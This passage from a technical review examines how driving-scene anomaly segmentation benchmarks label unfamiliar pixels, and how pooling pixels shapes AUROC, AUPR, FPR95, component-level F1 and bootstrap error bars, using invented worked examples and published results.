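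Researchers have also tested void pixels as training examples of unknown things. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk report that the unlabelled parts of Cityscapes lack diversity and that networks trained on them fail to generalise to other test sets. Chan and colleagues later got more mixed results with a void classifier, which learns from such pixels. Its FPR95 was lower than that of maximum softmax probability on two test sets that score the whole street scene (63.5% against 72.0%, and 15.3% against 40.5%), but higher on two that score only the road and the objects on it (41.5% against 16.6%, and 47.0% against 33.2%). Void pixels from German streets seem to help a network detect unknown objects in general, but to help little with lost cargo on a road.

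Calling the error on the horse "aleatoric" is also a problem. A foggy photograph is missing information, but a clear photograph of a horse is not, and the network's error comes from its list of classes. This matters when choosing a method, because a network that learns to predict its own errors on familiar images will learn about blurred edges and distant signs, but may learn nothing about horses. Williams therefore proposes training aleatoric methods on OoD images.

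Shoeb and colleagues take a similar position. They describe training on outlier images as turning epistemic uncertainty into aleatoric uncertainty, and ask whether objects are still truly OoD once a network has trained on them. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk acknowledge a mild overlap between their training outliers, which include cats, and their test images, which include dogs. A test pixel keeps its "OoD" label whatever a method has trained on, so a low false alarm rate can mean that the detector recognises unfamiliar things in general or that it has learned what the usual ones look like.

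### Three rules for the pixels in between

An evaluation can treat a near-distribution pixel, such as one showing heather, as a negative, leave it out, or treat it as a positive. The table shows the outcome under each rule for a detector that flags the pixel and for one that does not.

| Rule for the heather pixel | Detector flags it | Detector does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | False alarm | Correct |
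| Left out | No effect | No effect |
| Positive | Correct | Miss |

Treating heather as a negative makes sense for a designer who wants to find new kinds of object without flagging hillsides, while treating it as a positive suits one who wants to know when the vehicle has left the conditions of its training data. If heather is left out of the scoring, a detector that flags every hillside can score as well as one that flags none. A vehicle that stops at every alarm would be unusable in the Highlands with the first detector but might drive normally with the second. How much each rule changes a metric depends on how many such pixels the test images contain.

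In misclassification detection, by contrast, whether the heather pixel counts as an error depends on the label the network gives it.

### How the benchmarks apply them

Lost and Found is a set of German street scenes with small objects on the road. Its designers used the same set-up as Cityscapes, so its known classes look much as they did in training. They labelled the objects as positives and the road surface as negative, and nothing else in the image counts. Chan and colleagues criticise the labels because the positives include bicycles and children, which also appear in the Cityscapes training images. Other people in the dataset are not positives. A network that confidently and correctly labels a child as a person therefore produces a miss.

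Chan and colleagues corrected this by removing the images with such labels from the test set, which reduced it from 1,203 images to 1,043. The resulting set, LostAndFound-NoKnown, no longer penalises a network for recognising a child, but it cannot test what a detector does when a child and an unknown object appear together.

Fishyscapes is another benchmark for unknown objects in street scenes. One part contains Lost and Found images with refined labels, 100 for validation and 275 for testing, according to *Mask2Anomaly*. Here familiar buildings, trees and cars count as negatives along with the road. Another part, Fishyscapes Static, contains Cityscapes images with objects pasted in from Pascal VOC. Its known classes are not shifted, because the background is Cityscapes. Shoeb and colleagues left it out of their survey because many methods train on Cityscapes images with objects pasted in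 similarly, and may only learn to detect pasted objects.

BDD-Anomaly makes objects unknown by removing their classes from the known list. Its photographs come from the American driving collection BDD100K and include snow, rain and night scenes. The unknown classes, which count as positives, are motorcycles, trains and bicycles. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* (2024) also reports results on a variant in which only motorcycles and trains are unknown, while bicycles are a known class and the images that contain them stay in the training set. Flagging a bicycle is therefore correct in the original but a false alarm in the variant. Detectors for the two versions also train on different images, but the labelling difference alone means that their false alarm rates measure different things. A network trained on the same collection has already seen the varied weather,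 so neither version tests how detectors handle known classes under shifted conditions.

SegmentMeIfYouCan has two tracks with different labelling rules. RoadAnomaly21, the anomaly track, contains 100 web photographs from around the world, showing 26 types of unknown object that can appear anywhere in the image. Anything that fits one of the 19 Cityscapes classes is a negative. Chan and colleagues explicitly exclude things that merely look different, such as a car in a new colour, from their definition of an anomaly. Regions that clearly fit none of the classes are positives, except for things of little interest in a street scene, such as street lights, mountains and background water, which are labelled void.

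They also use void for ambiguous cases, including those caused by a strong domain shift, meaning a large difference in appearance from Cityscapes, because they want to measure only the detection of new kinds of object. A slightly unusual patch of terrain therefore counts as a negative, but a patch so unusual that the annotators are unsure of its class is left out of the evaluation. This means the hardest near-distribution pixels are the most likely to be missing, although they would show how a detector behaves near the boundary. The effect on the overall figures may still be small, because void pixels of all kinds make up only 4% of the track.

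Labelling RoadObstacle21, the obstacle track, doesn't require deciding which classes are new. Chan and colleagues introduced it partly because class boundaries are fuzzy, as between cars, vans and rickshaws. Any object surrounded by drivable road is positive, whatever its class. The road is negative, including parts that look different from the rest, and everything beyond it is void. A known object on the road would therefore count as an obstacle, but the designers chose only obstacles outside the Cityscapes classes, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps. The track's 327 images show 31 types of obstacle on various road surfaces, in clear weather, snow and darkness. The designers also collected 85 images in more extreme conditions, such as snowstorms, but left them out of their experiments because of the domain shift.

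| Test set | Positive | Negative | Left out | Are known classes shifted from Cityscapes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound-NoKnown | Unknown objects on the road | Road | Everything else (85% of pixels) | Very little |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | The same kinds of object | Known classes across the scene | 19% of pixels | Very little |
| RoadAnomaly21 | Unknown objects anywhere | Anything that fits a Cityscapes class | Ambiguous or uninteresting regions (4%) | Yes, but the most ambiguous pixels are void |
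| RoadObstacle21 | Any object on the road | Road, however it looks | Everything off the road (61%) | Yes, but only the road counts |

Chan and colleagues tested ten methods on two versions of Lost and Found, one that scores only the road and one that scores the whole scene. Eight had a higher FPR95 on the whole scene, while Mahalanobis distance and the void classifier had a lower one. Image resynthesis, which generates a new picture from the predicted labels and flags the places where it differs from the original, went from 8.8% on the road to 29.8% on the whole scene. Embedding density, which fits a probability distribution to the network's features on Cityscapes and flags improbable ones, went from 10.4% to 42.2%. The two versions use different selections of images, so the scored region may not explain the whole difference. But the objects and streets are of the same kind, and a street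 contains many more things that can trigger a false alarm than a road surface does.

Restricting the evaluation to the road also requires the vehicle to locate the road. Shoeb and colleagues note that in practice a separate network often has to find the drivable area first, and the task then becomes separating objects from their background. This could work well on familiar tarmac, but on an unpaved track that network has to classify the same near-distribution pixels that the scoring rule removed from the detector's test.

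### Evidence that unfamiliar known classes raise false alarms

A clean experiment would keep the unknown objects the same and change only the look of the known classes around them. Comparisons between benchmarks do not do this, but they are still informative if the reader takes into account how FPR95 is calculated. It is the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector catches 95% of the positives. If every road pixel scores 0.3 and every obstacle pixel scores 0.5, FPR95 is zero. If the obstacles are harder to detect and score only 0.2, the threshold has to drop to 0.2 and the whole road becomes a false alarm, although the road scores have not changed. A higher FPR95 can therefore come from known pixels that look more unusual or from unknown pixels that are harder to detect.

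LostAndFound-NoKnown and RoadObstacle21 both score only the road and the objects on it, but RoadObstacle21 has more varied surfaces and weather. Chan and colleagues conclude that domain shift degrades methods based on the statistics of Cityscapes, namely Mahalanobis distance and embedding density. The evidence is strong for embedding density, whose FPR95 rose from 10.4% on LostAndFound-NoKnown to 46.4% on RoadObstacle21. RoadObstacle21 contains only 388 obstacles, but at the benchmark's default threshold embedding density flagged nearly 11,000 separate regions, about 34 per image, in which obstacle pixels made up no more than a quarter of the area.

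The evidence that unfamiliar road raises false alarms is weaker for Mahalanobis distance. Its AUPR fell from 0.55 on LostAndFound-NoKnown to 0.21 on RoadObstacle21, but its FPR95 hardly changed (12.9% and 13.1%). Part of the fall in AUPR may come from the share of positives, which is about 0.8% of the scored pixels in the first set and 0.3% in the second. For maximum softmax probability, FPR95 halved, from 33.2% to 16.6%, and it fell for seven of the eleven methods that Chan and colleagues tested on both sets. Unfamiliar road therefore does not raise false alarms for every detector. The increase was clearest for the detector that measures how probable a pixel's features are under the training data, as expected, because such a detector responds to any change in appearance.

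Fishyscapes Static and RoadAnomaly21 differ in the whole scene, since the first has objects pasted into Cityscapes images and the second uses photographs from around the world. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025) lists results for ten methods on both test sets, and nine of them had a higher FPR95 on RoadAnomaly21. The rate rose from 0.8% to 14.6% for the method proposed in *Mask2Anomaly*, and from 5.0% to 15.0% for entropy maximisation. The increase could mean that unfamiliar surroundings cause false alarms. It is equally consistent with pasted objects being easy to detect for methods that trained on pasted objects, and these results are not enough to separate the two explanations.

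Hölle and colleagues are concerned with known classes that are rare in training. Roads and skies fill much of Cityscapes, while bicycles appear infrequently, and they argue that existing methods often mistake such rare classes for unknown objects. Their detector takes features from DINOv2, a large pretrained vision model, and passes each feature vector to a small classifier that separates Cityscapes pixels from pasted COCO objects. They trained the classifier in two ways. The standard version outputs a single probability. The evidential version outputs an amount of evidence for each answer, e₀ for "known" and e₁ for "unknown", and its score is

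(e₁ + 1) / (e₀ + 1)

The score is 1 when there is no evidence for either answer, approaches zero when there is strong evidence that the pixel is known, and is large when there is strong evidence that it is unknown. A pixel unlike anything in training should have little evidence either way, so it should rank between the clearly known pixels and the clearly unknown ones. Hölle and colleagues confirmed this tendency on Fishyscapes Static, where the standard classifier gave a higher probability of "unknown" than the evidential one for features far from every class average. The evidential version should therefore be less likely to flag a strange-looking bicycle, but it could also be less certain about a truly unknown object whose features are far from the training data.

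Across five test sets, the evidential version had an average FPR95 of 2.5%, against 4.4% for the standard version, and a higher average precision (0.91 against 0.87). The comparison is well controlled because the two versions share their features, architecture and training images, but it does not show that rare classes caused the false alarms. The largest improvement was on LostAndFound-NoKnown, where FPR95 fell from 6.6% to 1.2%. This set and RoadObstacle21 together account for about 60% of the total reduction over the five sets, and every negative pixel in both is road, one of the most common classes in Cityscapes. Most of the measured gain therefore came from road pixels rather than from rare classes such as bicycles. Counting false alarms by class would test directly whether rare classes cause them, but benchmarks that label pixels only as "anomaly", "not anomaly" or "void" do not include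 the classes needed.

Hölle and colleagues also describe the opposite problem, in which an unknown object has familiar parts. Their detector often fails to flag the tyres of an unknown vehicle and parts of trailers, because similar parts belong to known objects in Cityscapes. The annotators label the whole object unknown, so every unflagged tyre pixel counts as a miss, even though the tyre itself is familiar and the detector has recognised it.

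Some methods try to handle appearance shift and unknown objects separately. Shoeb and colleagues describe one called ATTA, which first uses general low-level features of the image to check whether the domain has shifted, and adapts the network if it has. It then looks for unknown objects with a classifier that has one extra class. This nearly doubles the running time. Because the first step assesses the whole image, it may miss a local change, such as a patch of heather in an otherwise ordinary street. ATTA has an FPR95 of 2.8% on the obstacle track, and several methods without such adaptation do better. However, the methods use different networks and training images, so these results are weak evidence of whether the adaptation itself helps.

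*Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) introduces ComsAmy, which it presents as the first benchmark designed to combine varied weather and complicated driving scenes with a wide range of unknown objects. BDD-Anomaly already had snow, rain and night scenes, but only three kinds of unknown object.

### Finding new objects or finding errors

One reason to count known things as negatives, even when they look unfamiliar, is that a detector is more useful if it locates unknown objects. If it flags the entire road whenever it snows, it cannot show where a fallen crate is. Chan and colleagues add that a segmentation network always misclassifies objects outside its classes, so the benchmark can label their pixels as errors without running a network. The labels are also the same for every network, which makes published results easier to compare. A separate score for the whole image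 can indicate snow or darkness, so the pixel scores can be used to locate objects.

Williams replies that safety depends more on whether the network's labels are wrong than on whether the pixels are OoD. Shoeb and colleagues unintentionally provide a good example when they discuss how a vehicle should respond to different OoD objects, contrasting a roadside billboard with a pedestrian in an unknown outfit. By their own definition the pedestrian is not OoD, because "person" is a known class. If a detector flags the pedestrian's pixels, a benchmark of new objects would therefore count a false alarm, whatever label the network gave them. But the warning could prevent an accident if the network labelled the pedestrian as a pole, and is unnecessary if the label was correct.

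Each labelling rule suits a different use. Someone searching recorded drives for objects to add to the list of classes needs labels for new objects, and has no use for thousands of images of snow. For a vehicle that slows down whenever pixels in its path have high scores, those labels test only part of what the score is used for. The false positive rate on such a benchmark also differs from the rate of needless braking, because some of the flagged pixels from known classes will have wrong labels.

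To tell whether a flag on a known pixel is useful or needless, an evaluator needs the pixel's true class, which few benchmarks supply. Shoeb and colleagues describe the usual practice as measuring the segmentation of known classes on the original dataset and the detection of unknown objects on an outside one. Accuracy is therefore measured on familiar streets and false alarms on unfamiliar ones, so the results don't show how many of the flagged known pixels the network had misclassified.

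The SAX test images have full class labels under the Cityscapes policy, so the predicted class can be checked on every pixel with a defined label. The Oxford group deliberately included both undefined objects and known classes that look very different. But the void label does not isolate unknown objects, because it can cover both a horse and an unreadable smudge in the distance. Counting all void pixels as unknown objects would reward a detector for flagging the smudge, while excluding them all would ignore the horse.

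## How pooling pixels changes the standard metrics

Most benchmarks for pixel scores pool the scored pixels of all test images and compute each metric once. The pool usually contains far more pixels of one kind than of another, and the metrics depend on these proportions. A detector can therefore get different results on two test sets even if it scores each kind of pixel the same way on both.

### AUROC as a weighted average

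Because AUROC compares a random positive with a random negative, it can be split up by kind of pixel. Suppose that OoD pixels are the positives, and that in-distribution and near-distribution pixels are both negatives. Let A(OoD, in) be the AUROC when all the negatives are in-distribution, and A(OoD, near) the AUROC when all of them are near-distribution. Drawing a random negative is the same as drawing its kind first, with probability equal to that kind's share of the negatives, and then drawing a random pixel of that kind. It follows that

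AUROC = w_in · A(OoD, in) + w_near · A(OoD, near)

where w_in and w_near are the two shares, which add up to 1. If near-distribution pixels count as positives instead, the same reasoning applies to the draw of a random positive:

AUROC = v_OoD · A(OoD, in) + v_near · A(near, in)

where v_OoD and v_near are the shares of the positives. Tied scores do not affect the argument, as long as each AUROC counts them as half.

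Sudjianto and Liu (2025), in *Decomposing Global AUC into Cluster-Level Contributions for Localized Model Diagnostics*, prove the general result for any number of groups. The AUROC for positives from group i and negatives from group j has the weight (Pᵢ/P) · (Nⱼ/N), where Pᵢ is the number of positives in group i, Nⱼ is the number of negatives in group j, and P and N are the totals. Sudjianto and Liu believe their decomposition is the first of its kind, but *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022), a paper on medical data, already contains the two-group version. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, split ranking errors into parts within and between groups of people. They found that a risk score can look equally good within each group and still be unfair when it ranks members of different groups against each other.

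Textbooks describe AUROC as independent of the share of positives, but *AUPIMO* (Bertoldo, Ameln and colleagues, 2024), a paper on finding defects in photographs of manufactured goods, reports that extreme imbalance between normal and anomalous pixels inflates it. The formula shows how both can be true. AUROC stays the same if the extra negatives are copies of existing ones, as in the six-pixel example, but in a real photograph they rarely are. A wider view of a street adds mostly sky and road, which are easy to rank below a horse, so w_in grows and AUROC rises.

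### One detector under three rules

An invented test set has 900,000 in-distribution pixels, 80,000 near-distribution pixels and 20,000 OoD pixels. The detector ranks OoD pixels above in-distribution ones with an AUROC of 0.98, OoD above near-distribution with 0.75, and near-distribution above in-distribution with 0.90. If near-distribution pixels are negatives, they make up 8.2% of the negatives, and

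AUROC = 0.918 × 0.98 + 0.082 × 0.75 = 0.961

If the evaluator leaves them out, AUROC is 0.98. If they are positives, they make up 80% of the positives, and

AUROC = 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.916

Suppose also that the detector's threshold flags 1% of the in-distribution pixels, 50% of the near-distribution pixels and 95% of the OoD pixels. It then flags 9,000, 40,000 and 19,000 pixels respectively, or 68,000 in total. These same flags give different results under different rules.

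| Rule for near-distribution pixels | AUROC | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.961 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 5.0% |
| Left out | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 1.0% |
| Positive | 0.916 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 1.0% |

Leaving out the near-distribution pixels raises AUROC by only 0.02 but more than doubles precision. These pixels have little weight in AUROC because they are few compared with the in-distribution pixels. Even if every near-distribution pixel scored higher than every OoD pixel, AUROC would still be 0.90. But they account for 40,000 of the 49,000 false alarms, so they greatly reduce precision.

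At this threshold, the detector catches exactly 95% of the OoD pixels, so FPR95 is 5.0% if near-distribution pixels count as negatives and 1.0% if the evaluator leaves them out. If they count as positives, the detector has to catch 95,000 of 100,000 positive pixels, including at least 75,000 near-distribution ones. That requires a much lower threshold, so FPR95 will be higher, but we can't calculate how much higher from these figures.

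The rule for near-distribution pixels can also change which of two detectors appears better. Suppose a second detector reacts less to unfamiliar appearance, with AUROCs of 0.97 for OoD over in-distribution, 0.95 for OoD over near-distribution and 0.60 for near-distribution over in-distribution. Its overall AUROC is higher than the original detector's when near-distribution pixels are negatives (0.968), slightly lower when the evaluator leaves them out (0.97 against 0.98) and much lower when they are positives (0.67 against 0.92). If a benchmark published the three pairwise AUROCs, readers could calculate the result for whichever rule suits their purpose.

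### AUPR and the share of positives

A detector that assigns scores at random flags the same fraction q of the P positives as of the N negatives. Its precision at every threshold is qP / (qP + qN), which equals P / (P + N), the share of positives, so its precision-recall curve is a flat line at that height. As Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) explain in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, a random detector's AUPR therefore equals the share of positives, while its AUROC is always 0.5. In the invented test set, a random detector's AUPR is 0.020 if near-distribution pixels are negatives, 0.022 if the evaluator leaves them out and 0.10 if they are positives.

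For any other detector, Christopher Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, gives a formula that relates precision to the ratio r of positives to negatives. (He works in Edinburgh and is not the Williams of the SAX research.) The formula is

precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR / r)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. With ten times as many OoD pixels in the invented test set and near-distribution pixels still negatives, precision at the same threshold would rise from 0.28 to 0.79, while AUROC would stay at 0.961.

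OoD pixels make up about 14% of the scored pixels in RoadAnomaly21, the anomaly track of SegmentMeIfYouCan, but only 0.3% in RoadObstacle21, the obstacle track. These shares are also the AUPR expected from a random detector. Chan and colleagues report an AUPR for maximum softmax probability of 0.28 on the anomaly track, about twice the random level, and 0.16 on the obstacle track, about fifty times the random level. FPR95 is also much lower on the obstacle track, which suggests that this track is easier for maximum softmax probability. Dividing AUPR by the random level does not make the tracks comparable, though, because even a perfect detector could reach only about seven times the random level on the anomaly track. The AUPR values for SAX need similar care, because the share of positives there falls as the network makes more errors.

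The share of positives in a benchmark is often a poor guide to the share in real driving. RoadAnomaly21's designers chose only images with at least one unknown object, whereas a vehicle may drive for hours without meeting one. *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems* (2024) warns that a precision-recall curve misrepresents the population of interest if the sampling design fixed the share of positives. It recommends drawing the curve for the share expected in use, and possibly for several shares. This requires no new images, because an evaluator can estimate TPR and FPR on the test set and insert any share into the precision formula, as *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) points out.

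On mixed images, that correction is not enough. It assumes that FPR stays the same in the new setting, but FPR is itself an average over in-distribution and near-distribution pixels, and their proportions change from place to place. An evaluator who knows how often the detector flags each kind of pixel can allow for this. Let s be the share of all pixels that belong to a kind, and f the fraction of that kind that the detector flags. With near-distribution pixels as negatives,

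precision = s_OoD · f_OoD / (s_OoD · f_OoD + s_near · f_near + s_in · f_in)

The table applies this to two invented places, with the pairwise AUROCs and flag rates of the original detector.

| Place | In-distribution | Near-distribution | OoD | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City street | 98.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.98 | 0.060 |
| Moorland road | 39.9% | 60% | 0.1% | 0.84 | 0.003 |

The share of positives and the detector's behaviour on each kind of pixel are the same in both places, but AUROC falls by 0.14 and precision falls to about a twentieth. In practice the detector's behaviour would probably change too, because near-distribution pixels on a moor may not score like those in a city.

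Whether AUPR or AUROC is the better metric for rare positives is disputed. Like Shoeb and colleagues, Chan and colleagues prefer AUPR, and *Open-World Panoptic Segmentation* (2024), which introduces a benchmark with several segmentation tasks, leaves AUROC out, citing work that calls it unfair for comparing methods. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that imbalance is not a reason to prefer AUPR. They show that the two metrics differ in how they weight false positives:

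AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPR = 1 − (N / (P + N)) · E[FPR(t) / F(t)]

Here t is the score of a randomly chosen positive, E is the average over such positives, and F(t) is the share of all pixels that score above t. F(t) is small when t is high, so AUPR penalises a false positive more heavily the higher it ranks. Swapping a positive with the negative directly above it raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises AUPR more when both scores are high.

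When a detector almost misses a horse, the horse's pixels have low scores, and raising them slightly barely improves AUPR. McDermott and colleagues argue that a metric should favour corrections at low scores when missing a positive is much worse than a false alarm, however rare positives are. This seems to apply to a vehicle approaching a horse. But AUPR's emphasis on high scores is useful when searching recorded drives for new kinds of object, because a person will inspect only the highest-scoring regions.

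McDermott and colleagues also prove that AUPR can favour groups with more positives. If the scores are well calibrated in one group and positives are rare enough there, the single ranking correction that raises AUPR most will almost certainly involve two members of the other group. In a simulation with positive rates of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly made small random changes to the ranking and kept the version with the best AUPR. AUROC rose in the 5% group and fell in the 1% group, whereas it rose in both when they chose by AUROC instead. Their groups were people or simulated cases, but images also differ greatly in their share of positive pixels. Choosing detectors by pooled AUPR may therefore mostly favour those that do well on images where an unknown object fills much of the frame.

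A detector can have a fairly good AUROC but a very low AUPR on real OoD pixels. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation*, tested detectors on maps that show a vehicle's surroundings from above. With motorcycles as the unknown class, one evidential network had an AUROC of 0.717 and an AUPR of 0.00075. Another detector on the same dataset had an AUROC of 0.503, which is almost random, and an AUPR of 0.00021. Motorcycles therefore probably cover about 0.02% of the map, and the evidential network's AUPR is three or four times the random level.

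In a simulated dataset with deer as the unknown class, two detectors ranked in opposite orders on AUROC and AUPR. Both had trained on other animals as examples of unknown objects. The detector based on logits had the higher AUROC (0.908 against 0.889), but the evidential network had almost twice the AUPR (0.147 against 0.078).

### Pooled and per-image results

Sudjianto and Liu's formula applies to images because they are also groups of pixels. Suppose a test set has 100 images, and the number of OoD pixels and the number of known pixels are each the same in every image. Only 1% of the pairs used to compute pooled AUROC then compare an OoD pixel with a known pixel from the same image. The other 99% compare pixels from different images. Per-image AUROC uses only same-image pairs, so it can differ greatly from pooled AUROC.

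For example, suppose the known pixels in image A score 0.1 and its OoD pixels score 0.4. In image B, which is darker, the scores are 0.5 and 0.8. All four groups have the same number of pixels. Each image has an AUROC of 1, because its OoD pixels score higher than its known pixels. When the two images are pooled, the OoD pixels of image A rank below the known pixels of image B. These make up a quarter of all pairs of one OoD pixel and one known pixel, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

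The pooled result is the relevant one for a vehicle that uses one fixed threshold. Any threshold low enough to detect the OoD pixels in image A also flags every known pixel in image B, so pooled FPR95 is 50%, although FPR95 is zero for each image separately. Bertoldo and colleagues show a real example in photographs of pills. The best detector on that dataset had a pooled AUROC of 0.987, yet it gave a normal pill higher anomaly scores than the defect on another pill.

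Per-image results would be more relevant if the vehicle adjusted its threshold to each frame. Subtracting each image's mean score turns the scores in both A and B into −0.15 and 0.15, and a threshold of zero then separates them perfectly. But even in a frame with no unknown object, some pixels score above the mean, so this threshold would cause false alarms in almost every ordinary frame. The subtraction would also remove the warning when everything in a frame is unfamiliar.

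Pooling can also make a detector look better than it is at locating objects. Suppose image C has 900 known and 100 OoD pixels, all scoring 0.2, and image D has 100 known and 900 OoD pixels, all scoring 0.7. The detector cannot tell the two kinds of pixel apart within either image, so the AUROC is 0.5 for each. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, because most OoD pixels are in the image with the higher scores. A threshold of 0.5 would catch 90% of the OoD pixels and flag only 10% of the known ones, but only because it flags all of image D. Something similar could happen in a test set where unknown objects appear mainly in snow or at night.

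Shoeb and colleagues pool all pixels in their survey because they say this reduces the influence of variation between images and reflects a method's overall effectiveness. Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk also compare scores with labels over all the pixels of a test set. Pooling prevents an image with only a few OoD pixels from contributing a very noisy AUROC with the same weight as every other image. However, differences in score level between images remain and cause ranking errors in the pool, as in images A and B.

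Per-image AUROC is also undefined for an image without positives. Almost every frame in ordinary driving has none, and excluding those frames would hide their false alarms.

The metric that Bertoldo and colleagues propose, AUPIMO, combines a shared threshold with a separate result for each image. It works like this:

1. For each threshold, compute the false positive rate in every normal image (one with no anomaly) and average these rates.
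2. Keep only the thresholds at which this average lies between 0.001% and 0.01%.
3. For each image that contains an anomaly, average its recall over those thresholds, spacing them evenly on a logarithmic scale of the false positive rate.

In an image of 2048 by 1024 pixels, the permitted false-alarm rates allow roughly 20 to 200 normal pixels to be wrongly flagged as anomalous. Each image's score is the share of its anomalous pixels that the detector finds at these rates. Bertoldo and colleagues found that no current detector was suitable for all 27 datasets, although the datasets had looked nearly solved when measured by AUROC.

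The method assumes that the normal images come from the same distribution as the training images. This is reasonable on a production line, but less so for a vehicle in a new region, where images without unknown objects can still contain near-distribution pixels. A threshold set on normal images from the training city would cause many more false alarms on a moor. Using normal images from the moor instead would raise the threshold and lower recall. The evaluator still has to decide how much unfamiliar scenery the detector must tolerate without raising an alarm.

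### Large objects and component-level metrics

Pixel metrics weight each object by its area in the image. When an object's distance from the camera doubles, it covers about a quarter as many pixels. A horse at 10 metres therefore counts about 64 times as much as the same horse at 80 metres, although the vehicle has more time to respond to the distant one. Suppose a test set contains one nearby elephant of 96,000 pixels and forty distant crates of 100 pixels each. A detector that finds the whole elephant but none of the crates misses forty of the forty-one objects, yet its pixel recall is 96% and it can have an excellent FPR95.

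SegmentMeIfYouCan therefore also scores connected regions, called components. Two pixels with the same label belong to one component if they touch, including at a corner. For a true component k, let K̂(k) be the union of all flagged components that overlap it, and A(k) the pixels of all other true components. Chan and colleagues define an adjusted intersection over union,

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ K̂(k)| / |(k ∪ K̂(k)) \ A(k)|

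where the bars count pixels and the backslash removes the pixels of A(k). Removing them means that one flagged region covering two neighbouring objects is not penalised for covering both. For a flagged component k̂, they measure precision, which they call the positive predictive value:

PPV(k̂) = |k̂ ∩ K| / |k̂|

where K is the set of all OoD pixels. A true component counts as found (TP) if its sIoU is above a limit τ, and as missed (FN) otherwise. A flagged component is a false positive (FP) if its PPV is at most τ. The summary is

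F1(τ) = 2·TP / (2·TP + FN + FP)

averaged over eleven values of τ from 0.25 to 0.75.

For example, a detector flags 3,000 of a horse's 4,000 pixels and 2,000 pixels of adjoining grass. The horse's sIoU is 3,000 / 6,000 = 0.5, and the flagged region's PPV is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6. The horse counts as found at τ = 0.25 but as missed at τ = 0.75, where the flagged region is also a false positive.

Component metrics can reveal failures that don't appear in pixel metrics. Entropy maximisation had the best AUPR on the anomaly track, at 0.86. But even at τ = 0.25, it missed 85 of the 262 unknown components and produced 413 false ones, and its average F1 was 0.35. In Shoeb and colleagues' results for the obstacle track, RbA has the best AUPR (0.95) but an average F1 of only 0.57, while a method listed as LR has a lower AUPR (0.92) and the best F1 (0.78).

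On LostAndFound-NoKnown, LR again has the best F1 (0.73), but its FPR95 is 100%. More than 5% of the obstacle pixels score no higher than the lowest-scoring road pixel, so detecting 95% of obstacle pixels requires flagging the entire road. A method that outlines most obstacles well and gives the rest no score would produce both results.

Component metrics also have a weakness on mixed images, because joining two flagged regions can turn a detection into a miss. Suppose the detector flags all 4,000 pixels of a horse and a separate region of 36,000 pixels of unfamiliar greenery that count as negatives. The horse counts as found and the greenery as one false positive, so F1 is 0.67. If a thin strip of flagged pixels joins the two regions, they become one component. The horse's sIoU and the component's PPV both drop to about 0.1, so the horse counts as missed, the component as a false positive,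 and F1 is zero. Pixel precision and recall hardly change. Unknown animals often stand next to vegetation, so this could happen regularly.

Chan, Rottmann and Gottschalk use a looser rule, under which a flagged region is correct if it contains at least one OoD pixel. They chose it to overlook as few hazards as possible. This rule would count the joined region as correct, even though nine-tenths of it is greenery. Both rules count each false region as one error regardless of its size, so twenty false specks add twenty errors while one huge false region adds only one. SegmentMeIfYouCan reduces the effect of specks by discarding flagged regions smaller than 500 pixels on the anomaly track and 50 pixels on the obstacle track.

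Component metrics also need a threshold to define the flagged regions. By default, SegmentMeIfYouCan uses the threshold that gives the best pixel-level F1 on the test set, so large objects and the mixture of pixels still influence the component results. Choosing a threshold this way requires labels, which a vehicle on the road does not have.

### Resampling images for error bars

A test set of 100 images can contain 200 million pixels, which might suggest that its metrics are almost free of sampling error. But neighbouring pixels usually show the same object under the same light, and the detector tends to get them right or wrong together. Suppose that each of 100 images contains one unknown object of 10,000 pixels, and that the detector finds 80 of the objects completely and misses the other 20 completely. Recall is 0.80. Treating the million OoD pixels as independent gives a standard error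 of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000,000) = 0.0004

whereas treating the 100 images as independent gives

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04

The second value is a hundred times larger, and it is the right one for predicting recall on another 100 images of the same kind. The first would make a difference of 0.01 between two detectors look conclusive, even though a single object could cause it.

A bootstrap that resamples images avoids this error and works for any pooled metric. The evaluator draws 100 images at random from the 100 test images, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator then pools all the pixels of the drawn images and recomputes the metric. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form an approximate confidence interval. To compare two detectors, the evaluator should use the same resampled images for both and record the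 difference each time, because an image that is hard for one detector is often hard for the other. When a metric gives one result per image, as AUPIMO does, ordinary statistical tests on those results serve the same purpose.

Even images may not be independent. According to Chan and colleagues, Lost and Found's images come from densely sampled video, and the 1,043 images of LostAndFound-NoKnown show only 12 scenes. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images from 8 scenes, while RoadAnomaly21's 100 images each show a different scene. To compute an interval from video frames, the evaluator should resample whole scenes. With only 8 or 12 scenes, the interval will be rough and probably wide, so small differences between detectors on the two test sets with repeated scenes are weak evidence of how the detectors would compare on other streets.

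## How surrounding pixels and whole-image training affect the scores

A segmentation network uses the area around a pixel as well as the pixel itself. An unknown object can therefore change the scores of familiar pixels beside it, and familiar surroundings can lower the object's score. If the only unfamiliar examples in training are whole images, the network can learn to recognise unfamiliar images without learning to find an unfamiliar object in a familiar street.

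### Context and class boundaries

A pixel's receptive field is the area of the image that can influence the network's output at that pixel. A 3 by 3 convolution combines each position with its eight neighbours. Two in a row cover 5 by 5 pixels, and ten cover 21 by 21. Segmentation networks widen the area further by working at reduced resolution. They need this context because a patch of plain grey could be road, wall or sky.

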